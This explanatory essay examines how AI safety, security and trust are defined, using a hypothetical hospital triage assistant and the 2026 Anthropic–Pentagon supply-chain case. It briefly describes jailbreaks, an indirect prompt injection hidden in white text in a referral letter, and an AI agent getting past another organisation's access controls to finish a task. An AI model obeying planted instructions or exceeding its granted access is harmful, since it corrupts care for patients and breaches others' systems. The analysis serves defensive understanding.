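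Tasioulas hoped the stretching of "safety" was an admission that the focus on existential risk had been too restrictive. In *Bletchley declaration on AI safety a good start*, Tasioulas, Landemore and Shadbolt explain that they had feared a summit on "safety" would present regulation as a technical problem for experts, when everyone affected should have a say. They also found the declaration's list of values muddled, because it named privacy separately from human rights and didn't rank the values. In *To the shoemakers and the ship builders*, Tasioulas (2025) later rejected the idea that any single concept, including safety, holds the key to the ethics of AI.

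This objection is stronger against a broad definition of a safe system than against a broad field of research. Researchers who study bias and researchers who study bioweapons can attend the same conference without treating their concerns as the same. But if a hospital rates its AI assistant only as "safe" or "unsafe", the rating may hide a choice between fairness and patient survival.

People who want to concentrate on catastrophes argue instead from scale. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that kills a million people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths. A triage assistant that causes 2 deaths a year in each hospital network would cause as many in a year if 500 networks used it. *Big bang, low bar* argues that the bar for taking a catastrophic danger seriously should be low, and criticises the journal *Nature* for dismissing leading scientists' warnings as fearmongering. *Safe AI and moral AI*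 accepts that a safe system may cause minor harms, and would put avoiding large-scale harm before other moral aims when they conflict.

Scale alone doesn't show where the next researcher should work. A project that lowered the chance of the disaster by a hundredth of its value would save 10 expected lives, while one that halved the assistant's errors in all 500 networks would save 500 lives a year. Supporters of work on catastrophic risk therefore add that it is neglected and that progress is possible. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* reports that the US charity organisations GiveWell and Open Philanthropy judged AI safety by these standards and rated its importance and neglectedness highest. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that under their concept, work on catastrophes would still get priority if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect it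 would not.

### Two proposals for widening the field

Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, focused more on who was setting the agenda for AI safety than on the field's boundaries. They noted that large companies were reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current products. They called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argued that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI. In their view, making AI safe includes reducing risks to human rights, social justice and democracy.

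Lazar and Nelson's claim about method doesn't depend on their claim about values. Even the most traditional list of harms would include a death that results from the cut in night staff, yet nobody could explain that death by examining the model alone. So someone who thinks democracy is a separate subject from safety can still accept that safety researchers need to study organisations.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, also want a broader field, but they stress its continuity with older engineering. They argue that tying AI safety to existential risk may exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public about what the field does, and create resistance to safety measures among people who doubt predictions about that risk. They still consider existential risk important and propose a pluralistic field that includes it.

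The evidence comes from a review of 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, found by November 2023. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour by AI systems, a category that included existential risk. But the search terms included "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", so the review was bound to include many papers on robustness. It also left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the work on existential risk appears.

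A later count, *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), gives a very different picture. Silva used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. The definitions partly explain this gap, because Silva placed most work on social bias under ethics and ordinary robustness in a separate class. Only 3 of the 254 papers that focused on race described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety, a more informative result because it depends less on those classes.

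Silva's figures also give some reason to doubt the complaint that AI safety research focuses on catastrophes at the expense of other harms. Only 28 of 2,182 safety papers covered biological weapons, dangerous capabilities, deception by models or methods of controlling models. Supporters of such work could cite this as evidence that it is neglected, although other safety research may also help to prevent catastrophes.

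### Three harms at the triage desk

The table applies three of these concepts to the hospital, as lists of harms that a safety assessment would have to cover.

| Harm | Health, property and environment | Catastrophes only | Any harm from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missed diagnosis of sepsis | Covered | Covered only as part of a much larger disaster | Covered |
| Lower rankings for one ethnic group | Covered where patients' health suffers | Not covered | Covered |
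| Nurses losing skill | A hazard, but not itself a harm | Not covered in a single hospital | Covered |

Few people would dispute that AI safety covers **the missed diagnosis**. The hospital would count missed urgent patients and deaths, then change its staffing or ask the vendor to improve the model. But even a faulty update that killed 200 people in one hospital network might not qualify under a definition limited to catastrophes, such as one quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which requires thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. If the vendor sent the same update to fifty networks, 10,000 people could die. No single hospital could see that total, so the vendor would have to act, and it would measure the worst loss that one update could cause across all its customers.

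**The lower rankings** resemble a real case that Silva recalls, in which a health algorithm led to too few referrals for Black patients. Suppose that one ethnic group makes up 10% of the network's 100,000 patients but 4 of the 10 urgent patients whom the assistant misses each year. The assistant then misses 4 in 10,000 of the group's members, six times the rate for everyone else. An engineer who checks only the overall rate of 1 in 10,000 would see nothing unusual. The hospital has to record results by ethnic group to find the problem, and even the traditional list of harms gives it reason to do so.

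The concepts lead to different conclusions when members of the group who have minor injuries wait twenty minutes longer but suffer no damage to their health. For Lazar and Nelson, this injustice is a safety problem, so the safety team would have to measure waiting times too. Tasioulas could call it equally wrong but make it the responsibility of whoever enforces the rules against discrimination. An advantage of measuring safety and fairness separately is that it shows when closing a gap increases total harm. The network could remove the gap in missed diagnoses by raising everyone's miss rate to 4 in 10,000, but it would then miss 40 urgent patients a year instead of 10, and expected deaths would rise from 2 to 8. A report that gave only the gap would show this as an improvement.

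**The loss of skill** may not harm any patients for years. Suppose nurses working alone used to miss 1 urgent patient in 100, but after three years with the assistant they miss 3 in 100 when working without it. Nobody may notice until the assistant fails and the nurses miss three times as many urgent patients as they used to. A safety engineer would treat the lost skill as a hazard and have the hospital schedule regular shifts without the assistant. She would also regularly repeat the test in which nurses sort past patients without seeing the ranking.

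If AI safety covers any harm from AI, it also covers harm to the nurses themselves. A nurse who can no longer sort patients without the assistant may find it harder to get a job elsewhere, even if the assistant never fails. Her employer and her union would then have a reason to act, and they would need to track nurses' careers as well as patients' outcomes.

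## Security: harm that someone intends

The missed sepsis, the unfair rankings and the nurses' lost skill can all happen without anyone intending them. A hospital also has to plan for people who want its triage assistant to fail or to favour them over other patients. An extortionist might scramble the rankings and demand money, and a man with a sore knee might try to move himself to the front of the queue. Security is protection against such people, but specialists disagree about whether the attacker's intent or the thing under attack defines it.

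### Intent and assets

The Society for Risk Analysis considers a system secure if it has no unacceptable risk from "intentional acts by intelligent actors". The society adds that people sometimes limit safety to unintentional events. If safety is limited in this way, every harm falls under either safety or security, but not both. Otherwise, security is part of safety.

Computer security specialists usually start from what they want to protect, and list three properties:

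- **Confidentiality** means that people without permission cannot see the data. The hospital loses it if a thief copies patients' records, or works out from the model's answers that a certain person's record was in the training data.
- **Integrity** means that nobody without permission has changed the data or the way the system works. An attacker could damage it by slipping false records into the training data.
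- **Availability** means that people with permission can use the system when they need it. Someone could flood the assistant with fake requests until it stops responding.

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, similarly distinguish safety, which typically prevents harm that a system might do to its surroundings, from security, which protects the system itself from malicious outsiders. Theft of the triage model would therefore be a security failure even if it harmed no patients.

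*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI security as a system's resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations, so that it keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability. A security problem then has three elements: an asset, which is something of value; an adversary, who wants to damage or exploit it; and a vulnerability, which is a weakness the adversary can use. In the case of the man with the sore knee, the asset is the ranking and the man is the adversary. The vulnerability might be that the assistant treats whatever patients type at check-in as an instruction.

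The hospital can't do much about impatient men, but it can address the other two elements. The vendor could repair the vulnerability. If a nurse regularly checked the waiting room, a false place on the list would be worth less to the man, so he would have less reason to try.

### A checksum and a secret key

Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference between safety and security with a message that may change on its way. The sender can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message m:

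S = CRC(m)

The receiver recalculates the checksum and compares it with the one sent. CRC, a real checksum formula, is much more complex, but adding the digits shows how the check works. A blood pressure of 85, low enough to suggest sepsis, has the checksum 13. If a faulty cable turns 85 into 65, the receiver gets 11 instead of 13 and detects the error.

An attacker who wants the patient to look healthy can change 85 to 125 and the checksum to 8. The receiver then finds nothing wrong. A better formula would catch more cable faults but would not stop her, because anyone can calculate a checksum. A message authentication code also requires a secret key k, which only the sender and receiver know:

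S = MAC(m, k)

Without the key, the attacker can't produce a matching code for 125. The code also detects cable faults, so this one security measure guards against both tampering and accidental faults. But it shows only that the message came from someone with the key and has not changed since. If the vendor sends a faulty update, as in design B, the code will still match.

### Why intent changes the mathematics

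Suppose that one unusual pattern of age, temperature and medication codes makes the assistant rank an urgent patient too low, and that it occurs by chance in one record in a million. Among the network's 100,000 patients a year, the expected number of such errors is:

100,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.1 a year

A safety engineer who sees one such error in ten years could reasonably work on something else first. But an attacker who knows the pattern and can edit records could cause the same error for 200 patients in one night. Qi and colleagues similarly point out that an attacker may be able to trigger a one-in-a-million failure every time.

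| | By chance | With an attacker who knows the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 0.1 a year | 200 in one attack |
| Errors after the pattern becomes ten times rarer among real patients | 0.01 a year | 200 in one attack |
| Share of errors in the 5% of hours when nobody checks the list | About 5% | Up to 100% |

The last row matters because hospitals rely on several barriers at once. An attacker can wait until the nurse is away, whereas accidents happen regardless of whether the nurse is there. Barriers that fail independently in ordinary use may therefore fail together during an attack.

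Random testing is also a poor way to find the weakness, because a test on 10,000 ordinary records has a 99% chance of missing the pattern. But an attacker can search for the pattern by changing a record a little at a time and watching how the ranking changes.

Developers who want to reduce accidents usually choose the model h with the lowest average loss, E[L(h(X), Y)]. Against an attacker, they try to minimise the loss from the worst change she could make:

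E[max over a in A of L(h(a(X)), Y)]

Here, a is a change to the patient's record X, and A is the set of changes the attacker can make. The formula shows two ways to improve security. Developers can make h less vulnerable to hostile changes, or the hospital can shrink A. For example, if only nurses can enter blood pressures, an attacker in the waiting room can change only the text she types about her symptoms.

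Qi and colleagues conclude that past data are less useful for estimating security failures, because attackers keep changing their methods and need only one weak point. Probabilities are still useful, though. If there is a 2% chance each year that someone alters 200 records, the expected number of errors rises from 0.1 to 4.1, which is enough to justify some spending. Murray and colleagues' cybercrime models work in much the same way. But the 2% figure is much less stable than the one-in-a-million figure, because it could jump as soon as somebody publishes the pattern and fall again if attackers find a hospital that is easier to attack.

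How much a remaining weakness matters depends on the attacker, so the idea that a system is only as strong as its weakest point can also mislead. Removing 99 of 100 weaknesses helps a lot against a thief who wants quick money and may give up if the last one takes months to find, but a hostile government may keep looking.

### Hard cases for the intent line

"Intentional" could describe the act, the harm or the breaking of a rule. The man with the sore knee wants to be seen first, but he doesn't want the woman with sepsis to die, even if his actions cause her death. Lin and colleagues' definition of an adversary can still include him, since it covers people who pursue "unauthorized objectives". The table separates these possibilities for three awkward cases.

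| Case | Does anyone intend harm? | Does anyone knowingly break the rules? | What does the system lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks a chatbot for help making a poison, and gets it | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| A patient hides an instruction in a referral letter to be ranked first | Probably not | Yes | Integrity |
| A nurse pastes patients' records into a public chatbot to get a summary | No | Not if nobody told her the rule | Confidentiality |

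**Dangerous help from a model** is a security matter if security is defined by intent, because the user means to poison someone. But he hasn't attacked the model, which responded as it would to any user. Safety researchers usually respond by training models to refuse such requests. A determined user may then try a jailbreak, a message written to get around the refusal, and defending against jailbreaks is clearly security work. Qi and colleagues conclude that preventing malicious use requires both safety and security work.

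Qi and colleagues' account also helps with a dispute over whether jailbreaks matter. Critics argued that the bomb-making instructions from jailbroken models were too naive to be useful in practice. From a security perspective, the broken safeguard is a failure even if the instructions are useless, because the same weakness would be far more dangerous in a more capable model. That is a good reason to study jailbreaks on weak models, but not to count every jailbreak as a serious harm. Qi and colleagues treat attempts to trick a model only out of curiosity or for fun as a grey area.

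Whether a harm is classed as a safety or a security problem can affect who is liable for it. Qi and colleagues suggest that a US court could hold a company liable if its model caused harm and it had no safeguards. If users deliberately got around good safeguards, the court might decide that the company did not cause the harm. Qi and colleagues stress that this area of law is unsettled.

**Instructions hidden in a document** are called indirect prompt injection. The letter might contain a line in white type, invisible to the nurse, telling the assistant to give priority to the person carrying it. This is the clearest security case of the three, with an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability. The same weakness can also cause an accident, because the assistant might obey a family doctor who writes "please see this patient first thing" about a routine appointment. The vendor should fix both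 problems together, so sorting them by intent would only be a distraction.

**The careless insider** is the hardest case for definitions based on intent. Lin and colleagues mention malicious insiders, but the nurse is only trying to save time. If security requires an adversary, her leak isn't a security failure. Under the York study's narrow definition of harm, it usually isn't a safety failure either. Neither field then covers the leak, although thousands of patients have lost their privacy. The hospital's security team should handle it anyway, because computer security has long included precautions against weak or shared passwords.

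An AI agent might get past another organisation's access controls to finish a task, without any person intending it to. The victim would have suffered a breach, but whether the breach was intentional depends on whether the agent counts as an "intelligent actor".

Intent is therefore most useful for choosing methods. People who expect an adversary look for the worst case and use secret keys, while those who expect accidents study averages and use checksums. Intent is a poor guide to who should be responsible, because a hospital may not learn for months whether a strange ranking was an accident or an attack.

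### Security of, with and from AI

The US security specialist Schneier (2026), in *AI Security*, divides the subject into security of AI, security with AI and security from AI. He doesn't define the terms, but the prepositions suggest their meanings. Security of AI would protect the triage assistant from tampering. Security with AI would use a model to defend something else, for instance by spotting suspicious log-ins to the hospital's records. Security from AI would protect the hospital from what other people's AI systems do, such as helping a criminal write ransomware.

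This division sorts problems by the role of the AI system, so it can handle cases where intent is unclear. For example, an intrusion by an agent that nobody told to break in belongs under security from AI. One incident can involve all three topics. If a criminal uses a model to find the misleading record pattern, the hospital needs security of its assistant and security from the criminal's model. If a second model detects the altered records, the hospital gets that security with the help of AI. Schneier wants researchers to know which topic they are working on. If the topics are confused, a hospital that buys an AI tool to detect intruders could believe it has made its triage assistant secure.

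### How safety and security affect each other

Safety often requires security. An attacker who takes over a self-driving car can make it crash, even if its engineers prepared it well for rain and fog. Safety measures can also become targets. Lin and colleagues compare an emergency shutdown to a building's fire suppression system, which also needs protection from tampering. If the hospital has a button that switches off a malfunctioning assistant, anyone who gets access to the button can switch off a working assistant when the hospital needs it most.

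Security also depends on safety, because attackers can exploit safety flaws. An assistant that follows instructions too readily will make mistakes with honest patients and be easier for dishonest ones to manipulate. But neither guarantees the other. Lin and colleagues note that a medical AI system can protect its data well and still be unsafe because of bias.

Some measures support both safety and security. If the assistant shows which parts of a record led to a ranking, a nurse may notice that one sentence in a referral letter moved a patient to the top, whether the family doctor wrote it innocently or the patient planted it. However, the same display would show an attacker which sentences raise a patient's ranking. The hospital could get most of the benefit by showing explanations to nurses but not to patients.

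In other cases, safety and security directly obstruct each other. In adversarial training, developers train a model on inputs designed to fool it, which can make it less accurate on ordinary ones. Suppose that the ordinary triage model misses 10 urgent patients a year and an attacker could make it miss 200 more. A hardened model misses 15, but an attacker could add only 20. If p is the chance of an attack in a given year, the expected numbers of missed patients are:

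- ordinary model: 10 + 200p
- hardened model: 15 + 20p

The hardened model is better only if p is above about 2.8%. Below that, the hospital would accept five extra missed patients every year to protect against an unlikely attack. The choice depends on an estimate of p, and past data are a weak basis for that estimate.

Each field can also misjudge the other's work. Security researchers tend to discount a defence once one attack gets past it, but it may still prevent many accidents. For example, a company can add a hidden mark to AI-generated text so that software can identify it. The mark helps identify undisguised text, but a determined forger can remove it by rewording the text. Qi and colleagues warn that policymakers may write rules suited to undisguised text and expect them to stop forgers too.

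The US Food and Drug Administration already had a framework for managing the risks of medical devices, but in 2014 it still had to issue guidance to get manufacturers to consider cybersecurity. Congress made this a legal requirement in 2022. This is fairly good evidence that a general duty to manage risk doesn't by itself make people think about attackers. Joint assurance cases and security versions of hazard analysis are attempts to correct this.

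Safety and security researchers have often worked separately. Qi and colleagues point to a safety programme of the US National Science Foundation that excluded research on protecting systems from adversaries, while the Pentagon's research agency DARPA funded such work separately. They also report that the technical report on Meta's Llama 2 model uses the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, and that none of those five mentions concerns the security of AI. Word counts can miss security work described in other terms.

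The separation between AI safety and cybersecurity has since become a dispute. In October, Booth (2026), in *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds*, described the two communities as clashing over how to keep AI under control and who gets to decide whether it is safe. Better definitions could help with the first question, but people who agree on every definition could still disagree about the second because it is partly about authority.

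### Whose security

Security is always the security of someone in particular. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes, and not on bias or freedom of speech. That June, the US Department of Commerce turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose stated priorities also included cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

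"Security" in the British name mainly means national or public security, which differs from computer security. A model that gives instructions for making a nerve agent endangers the public even if nobody has tampered with it. A queue-jumper who tricks the triage assistant is a problem for computer security but hardly for national security. The new names are weak evidence of what the institutes do, since both already studied weapons and cyberattacks under their old names. The statement about bias is more informative because it excludes a kind of harm. If the triage assistant ranked one ethnic group too low, the hospital could not expect the British institute to make that a priority.

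Some languages use one word for both safety and security, including Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*). Qi and colleagues describe how this mattered in nuclear diplomacy. The United States could often share safety techniques with other countries, but information about security might reveal weaknesses in its own systems, so negotiators had to specify which they meant. An agreement on "AI safety" could cause the same confusion. One government might think it had promised to exchange accident reports, while another expected details of how to protect models from theft.

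### The Pentagon and Anthropic

One issue in a 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic was whether a supplier's openly declared restrictions can be a security risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the background. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms of use for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

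Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, called the concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over his department. After Anthropic refused to meet a final deadline, the government designated the company a supply-chain risk in late February and early March under two laws, which led to cases in two courts.

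The law before the California court covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. In August, the judge held that it targets covert acts, such as hidden malicious code, not public positions on contract terms. The government first warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation, but later argued instead that the company might "poison" a future update. The judge found that Anthropic could not access its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining reason was that it did not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's statements to the press. The judge ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

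In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. As the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains, that law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to disrupt its function. The majority gave two main reasons:

- Restrictions that Anthropic had built into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users.
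- A disagreement over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a current overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work as needed.

The majority also held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on regulation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority suggested that an unpredictable model and a lack of trust in its vendor could be reason enough. The third judge, Karen Henderson, who later dissented, said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

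The two rulings rest on different ideas of security, though they do not strictly contradict each other because the laws use different words. The California court looked for a hostile actor with a hidden plan, while the majority in Washington looked at whether the system would function. The second is closer to a concern about availability, since a commander whose software refuses a task has lost the use of it, whatever the vendor's motive.

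The Pentagon's best argument is that armed forces need tools they can depend on in combat. This is a strong reason not to buy a product with restrictions, but it less clearly justifies a security designation. A customer who knows about a restriction can plan around it or choose another supplier, which a victim of sabotage cannot do. Anthropic's best argument is that refusing to let a model be used for tasks it does unreliably is an ordinary safety precaution. That argument fits autonomous weapons better than surveillance, because part of the objection to surveillance was moral and would remain even if the model made no mistakes.

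A hospital could face a milder version of the same conflict. The triage vendor might openly prohibit using its rankings to send patients home, which few managers would call an attack. But if the assistant enforced the rule by shutting down on a crowded night, patients could suffer as much as if an extortionist had shut it down. The hospital would want to test such limits before installing the assistant and keep its printed triage forms ready.

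On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), objects that the ruling gives the government power over all contractors "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive". CCIA, a technology trade association, made a related complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), warning of more uncertainty for contractors. On 20 November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

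## Trust and trustworthiness

The US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk partly because it did not trust the company. That could mean officials expected Claude to fail at certain tasks, suspected Anthropic of ill will, or doubted that the company would do what a military supplier ought to do. Each of these complaints calls for different evidence. A hospital's request that nurses "trust" a triage assistant is also ambiguous, because it could mean trusting the software, the vendor or the managers who installed it.

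### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Reliance is acting on the expectation that something will perform. A nurse relies on the triage assistant whenever she treats patients in the order it gives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* cites Richard Holton's view that people can rely on an event while doubting that it will happen, because they only need to plan as if it will. The nurse may also rely on the assistant because she has no alternative, for example when she is alone at night with 40 patients.

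Trust involves accepting vulnerability. Most philosophers think of it as reliance plus an extra factor, but disagree about what that factor is. People usually trust someone to do something in particular. A patient may trust a nurse to notice sepsis but not to repair a car.

Trustworthiness is the property of a person, organisation or system that makes trust in it warranted. People can misjudge it even when they reason well. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who trusts a system because of favourable performance reports that turn out to be forged. She had good evidence, but the system did not deserve her trust. People can also trust a trustworthy system for a poor reason, as when a nurse follows an accurate assistant only because its screen looks professional.

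Distrust is more than the absence of trust. A nurse on her first day may neither trust nor distrust the assistant. Distrust also differs from a decision not to rely on something. Managers who don't use the assistant for children because the vendor designed it for adults aren't accusing anyone of wrongdoing. They would distrust the vendor if they suspected it of hiding bad results for children, and the vendor would then have reason to take offence.

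### What trust adds to reliance

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The person who trusts expects the other party to do something important to her, whether or not she can monitor or control that party. In this model, trust depends on how she rates the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity, and on her general tendency to trust people.

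The definition separates trust from predictability and cooperation. If a boss always punishes whoever brings bad news, his employees can predict his behaviour but will still be unwilling to tell him bad news. Two employees who distrust each other may still cooperate well because a powerful manager would punish either of them for cheating.

In the political scientist Russell Hardin's "encapsulated interest" account, trusting someone means believing that he counts your interests among his own, typically because he wants his relationship with you to continue. This fits many business relationships. The triage vendor, for example, wants the hospital network to renew its contract, so it has a reason to care whether the assistant works.

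The main objection is that someone may want to keep a relationship for the wrong reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only so that he can keep fantasising about them. He is reliable, but the women would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. Similarly, a vendor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to fix the errors that managers notice, but less reason to look for missed patients if nobody counts them.

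The philosopher Annette Baier describes trust as reliance on another person's goodwill. This explains why people feel betrayed when someone they trusted lets them down, but only disappointed when an alarm clock fails. However, relying on someone's goodwill seems to be neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting them. People trust strangers without assuming that the strangers care about them, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her.

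Other philosophers base trust on what people ought to do. Nickel and Vaesen (2012), in *Risk and Trust*, distinguish predictive expectations, which are beliefs about what will happen, from normative expectations, which are judgements about what should happen. If a nurse ignores a patient who is getting worse, the patient may be surprised, and can also blame her because she should have helped. On some versions of this account, it hardly matters whether the nurse acts out of kindness, professional pride or fear of losing her job, as long as she does what she should.

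Normative expectations seem the most useful basis for trust in a hospital, because managers can write down what staff and vendors owe patients and check whether they do it. But written duties don't cover everything people trust each other to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a sailor who was struggling in the water with others after his ship sank. He trusted his rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first, because the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats. He felt betrayed when the rescuers did their duty. Because of such cases, some philosophers think there are several kinds of trust.

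### Why trust needs risk and uncertainty

Bareis argues in *The trustification of AI* that people with perfect knowledge of and control over their technology would not need trust. They would not have to depend on anyone's competence or good intentions, because they would know the outcome, and they would not be vulnerable to errors, because they could correct every one.

Nickel and Vaesen give the example of a client who hires a company to dredge a harbour. The client could trust the company because of its reputation and the regulators who supervise it. She could instead study the risks, choose the methods herself, monitor each stage and take out insurance. The more of this she does, the less she depends on the company and the less she needs to trust it.

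A triage nurse could examine every patient before accepting the assistant's ranking. At three minutes for each of the network's 100,000 patients, this would take 5,000 hours a year. The nurses would then have little need to trust the assistant, but the assistant would also save them little work. Trust is valuable partly because it lets people skip such checks and spend the time on something else, but it is dangerous because people who skip the checks can miss the system's mistakes.

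Nickel and Vaesen describe a view on which people often investigate someone closely while establishing trust and largely stop once they have established it. This is more plausible than the view that collecting evidence about a system destroys trust in it. A year of reviewed cases could therefore give nurses a good reason to trust the assistant, while a rule that they must recheck every ranking would leave little for them to trust it with. Monthly audits fall between the two, and the hospital should keep them even if they reduce the need for trust, since its aim is to protect patients.

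Risk also makes trust harder to justify. Nickel and Vaesen imagine the organiser of a protest group under a repressive government. She can't recruit anyone without trusting him to keep the group secret, but if she chooses badly she will go to prison. One family of theories treats her decision as a bet. Suppose that p is the probability that the other party performs, G is the gain if it does and L is the loss if it doesn't. Reliance is worthwhile, compared with doing nothing, if:

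p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (G + L)

If a wrong ranking would do four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the nurse should rely on the assistant only if it is right more than 80% of the time. If a wrong ranking would do 999 times as much harm, the threshold rises to 99.9%. She could therefore reasonably rely on the same assistant for a sprained ankle but not for chest pain.

The formula explains when to rely on something better than it explains what trust is. Under the formula, close monitoring and a large insurance policy would be excellent grounds for trust, but they are reasons why the client doesn't need to trust the dredging company. Another group of theories holds that people who trust stop calculating, at least in part, as some patients do when they agree to surgery. This describes many patients accurately, but it doesn't help a hospital decide whether their trust is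 warranted.

### Whether anyone can trust an AI system

In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) argues that people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them. He compares a burglar, who relies on a homeowner to leave for work at nine, with a patient who expects his doctor of 15 years to relieve his pain. Only the patient trusts the person he relies on. Hatherley then goes through the main accounts of how trust differs from reliance and finds that AI systems lack what each requires. They have no goodwill and no interests of their own, and nobody can sensibly blame them. If an AI assistant's mistake kills a patient, people look for the responsible designers, clinicians or managers.

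The table applies the four accounts to a patient and the triage assistant.

| Account | What trust requires | Can the patient trust the assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Mayer and colleagues | Willingness to be vulnerable to a party that seems to act with a will of its own | Only if the assistant seems that way to her |
| Hardin | Belief that the other party's interests include her own | No, because software has no interests |
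| Baier | Reliance on goodwill | No, because software has no goodwill |
| Normative expectation | Judgement that the other party ought to perform and is answerable for it | No, because only people and organisations can answer for a failure |

Mayer and colleagues give a different result because their definition depends partly on how the person who trusts sees the other party. A patient who chats with the assistant may come to feel that it cares about her. A psychologist could then study her trust, even though a philosopher could say that she is mistaken about what the assistant is. Hardin himself wrote that he would not trust a "fully programmed automaton", even one built to serve his interests, though he might rely on it heavily.

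One reply is that people who trust an AI system really trust the people and institutions behind it. Baltes and colleagues describe research on "trust transference", in which people's trust in a company carries over to its AI system if they see a meaningful connection between the two. They also cite work arguing that users need evidence about an assistant's design, its developer's practices and the outside bodies that oversee both. On this view, a patient trusts the hospital to choose a good assistant and to keep enough nurses on duty, and she could feel betrayed by its managers if they cut the night shift.

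This reply explains a lot, but trust in an organisation is only indirect evidence about its product. An honest and careful vendor can still release a faulty update. The patient also trusts many parties, and each may expect another to catch the error.

A second reply still applies the word "trust" to AI systems but ties it to a stated function. Alon Jacovi and colleagues proposed in 2021 that a person trusts an AI model to fulfil a particular "contract", such as making equally accurate predictions for every ethnic group. The person must believe that the model will fulfil the contract and accept being vulnerable if it doesn't. The model is trustworthy with respect to the contract if it can fulfil it. The person's trust is warranted if this ability causes it, so that they would trust the model less if it became less able to fulfil the contract.

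An advantage of defining trust by a contract is that someone has to write down what the system is trusted to do. "Nurses trust the assistant" is vague, but the hospital can test the claim that "nurses trust the assistant to recognise sepsis in adults". However, the model hasn't promised anything, and only people can be at fault if its performance falls short of the contract. Jacovi and colleagues therefore describe something closer to well-founded reliance than to trust in Baier's sense.

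Isaac (2025), in *Navigating Trust in Transformative Technologies*, proposes another way to keep the word "trust". He distinguishes moral trust, which concerns someone's values, from epistemic trust, which concerns knowledge. He also separates trust in an individual from trust in a collective, and trust in an output from trust in the whole process behind it. Of the eight resulting combinations, Isaac thinks only one suits AI: epistemic trust in a collective and its whole process. This is good advice for the managers who buy the assistant, but a nurse using it has to decide whether to trust a single output, and she can't inspect the process before the next patient arrives.

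Hatherley is right that goodwill, betrayal and blame don't apply between a patient and a piece of software. But nurses can have excellent grounds for relying on an assistant they can't trust, so his point doesn't show that they should follow it less often. He also worries that doctors will have to defer to AI systems that outperform them, and that patients will lose a trusting relationship with their doctors as a result. That could happen if a hospital forbids staff to overrule the assistant. Otherwise, a patient can still trust a nurse to know when to follow it.

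### Calibrated trust

In their well-known 2004 model of trust in automation, John Lee and Katrina See call the match between a person's trust and what the system can actually do "calibration". Baltes and colleagues explain that too much trust can lead people to misuse a system, and too little can lead them not to use it when they should.

Suppose the assistant assigns each patient one of five levels of urgency and is right in 90% of cases. A nurse judging alone is right in 80% of cases, and her errors are independent of the assistant's. When she overrides the assistant, she uses her own judgement.

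| What the nurse does | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Always uses her own judgement | 80% |
| Overrides a random fifth of cases | 88% |
| Always follows the assistant | 90% |
| Overrides exactly when the assistant is wrong | 98% |

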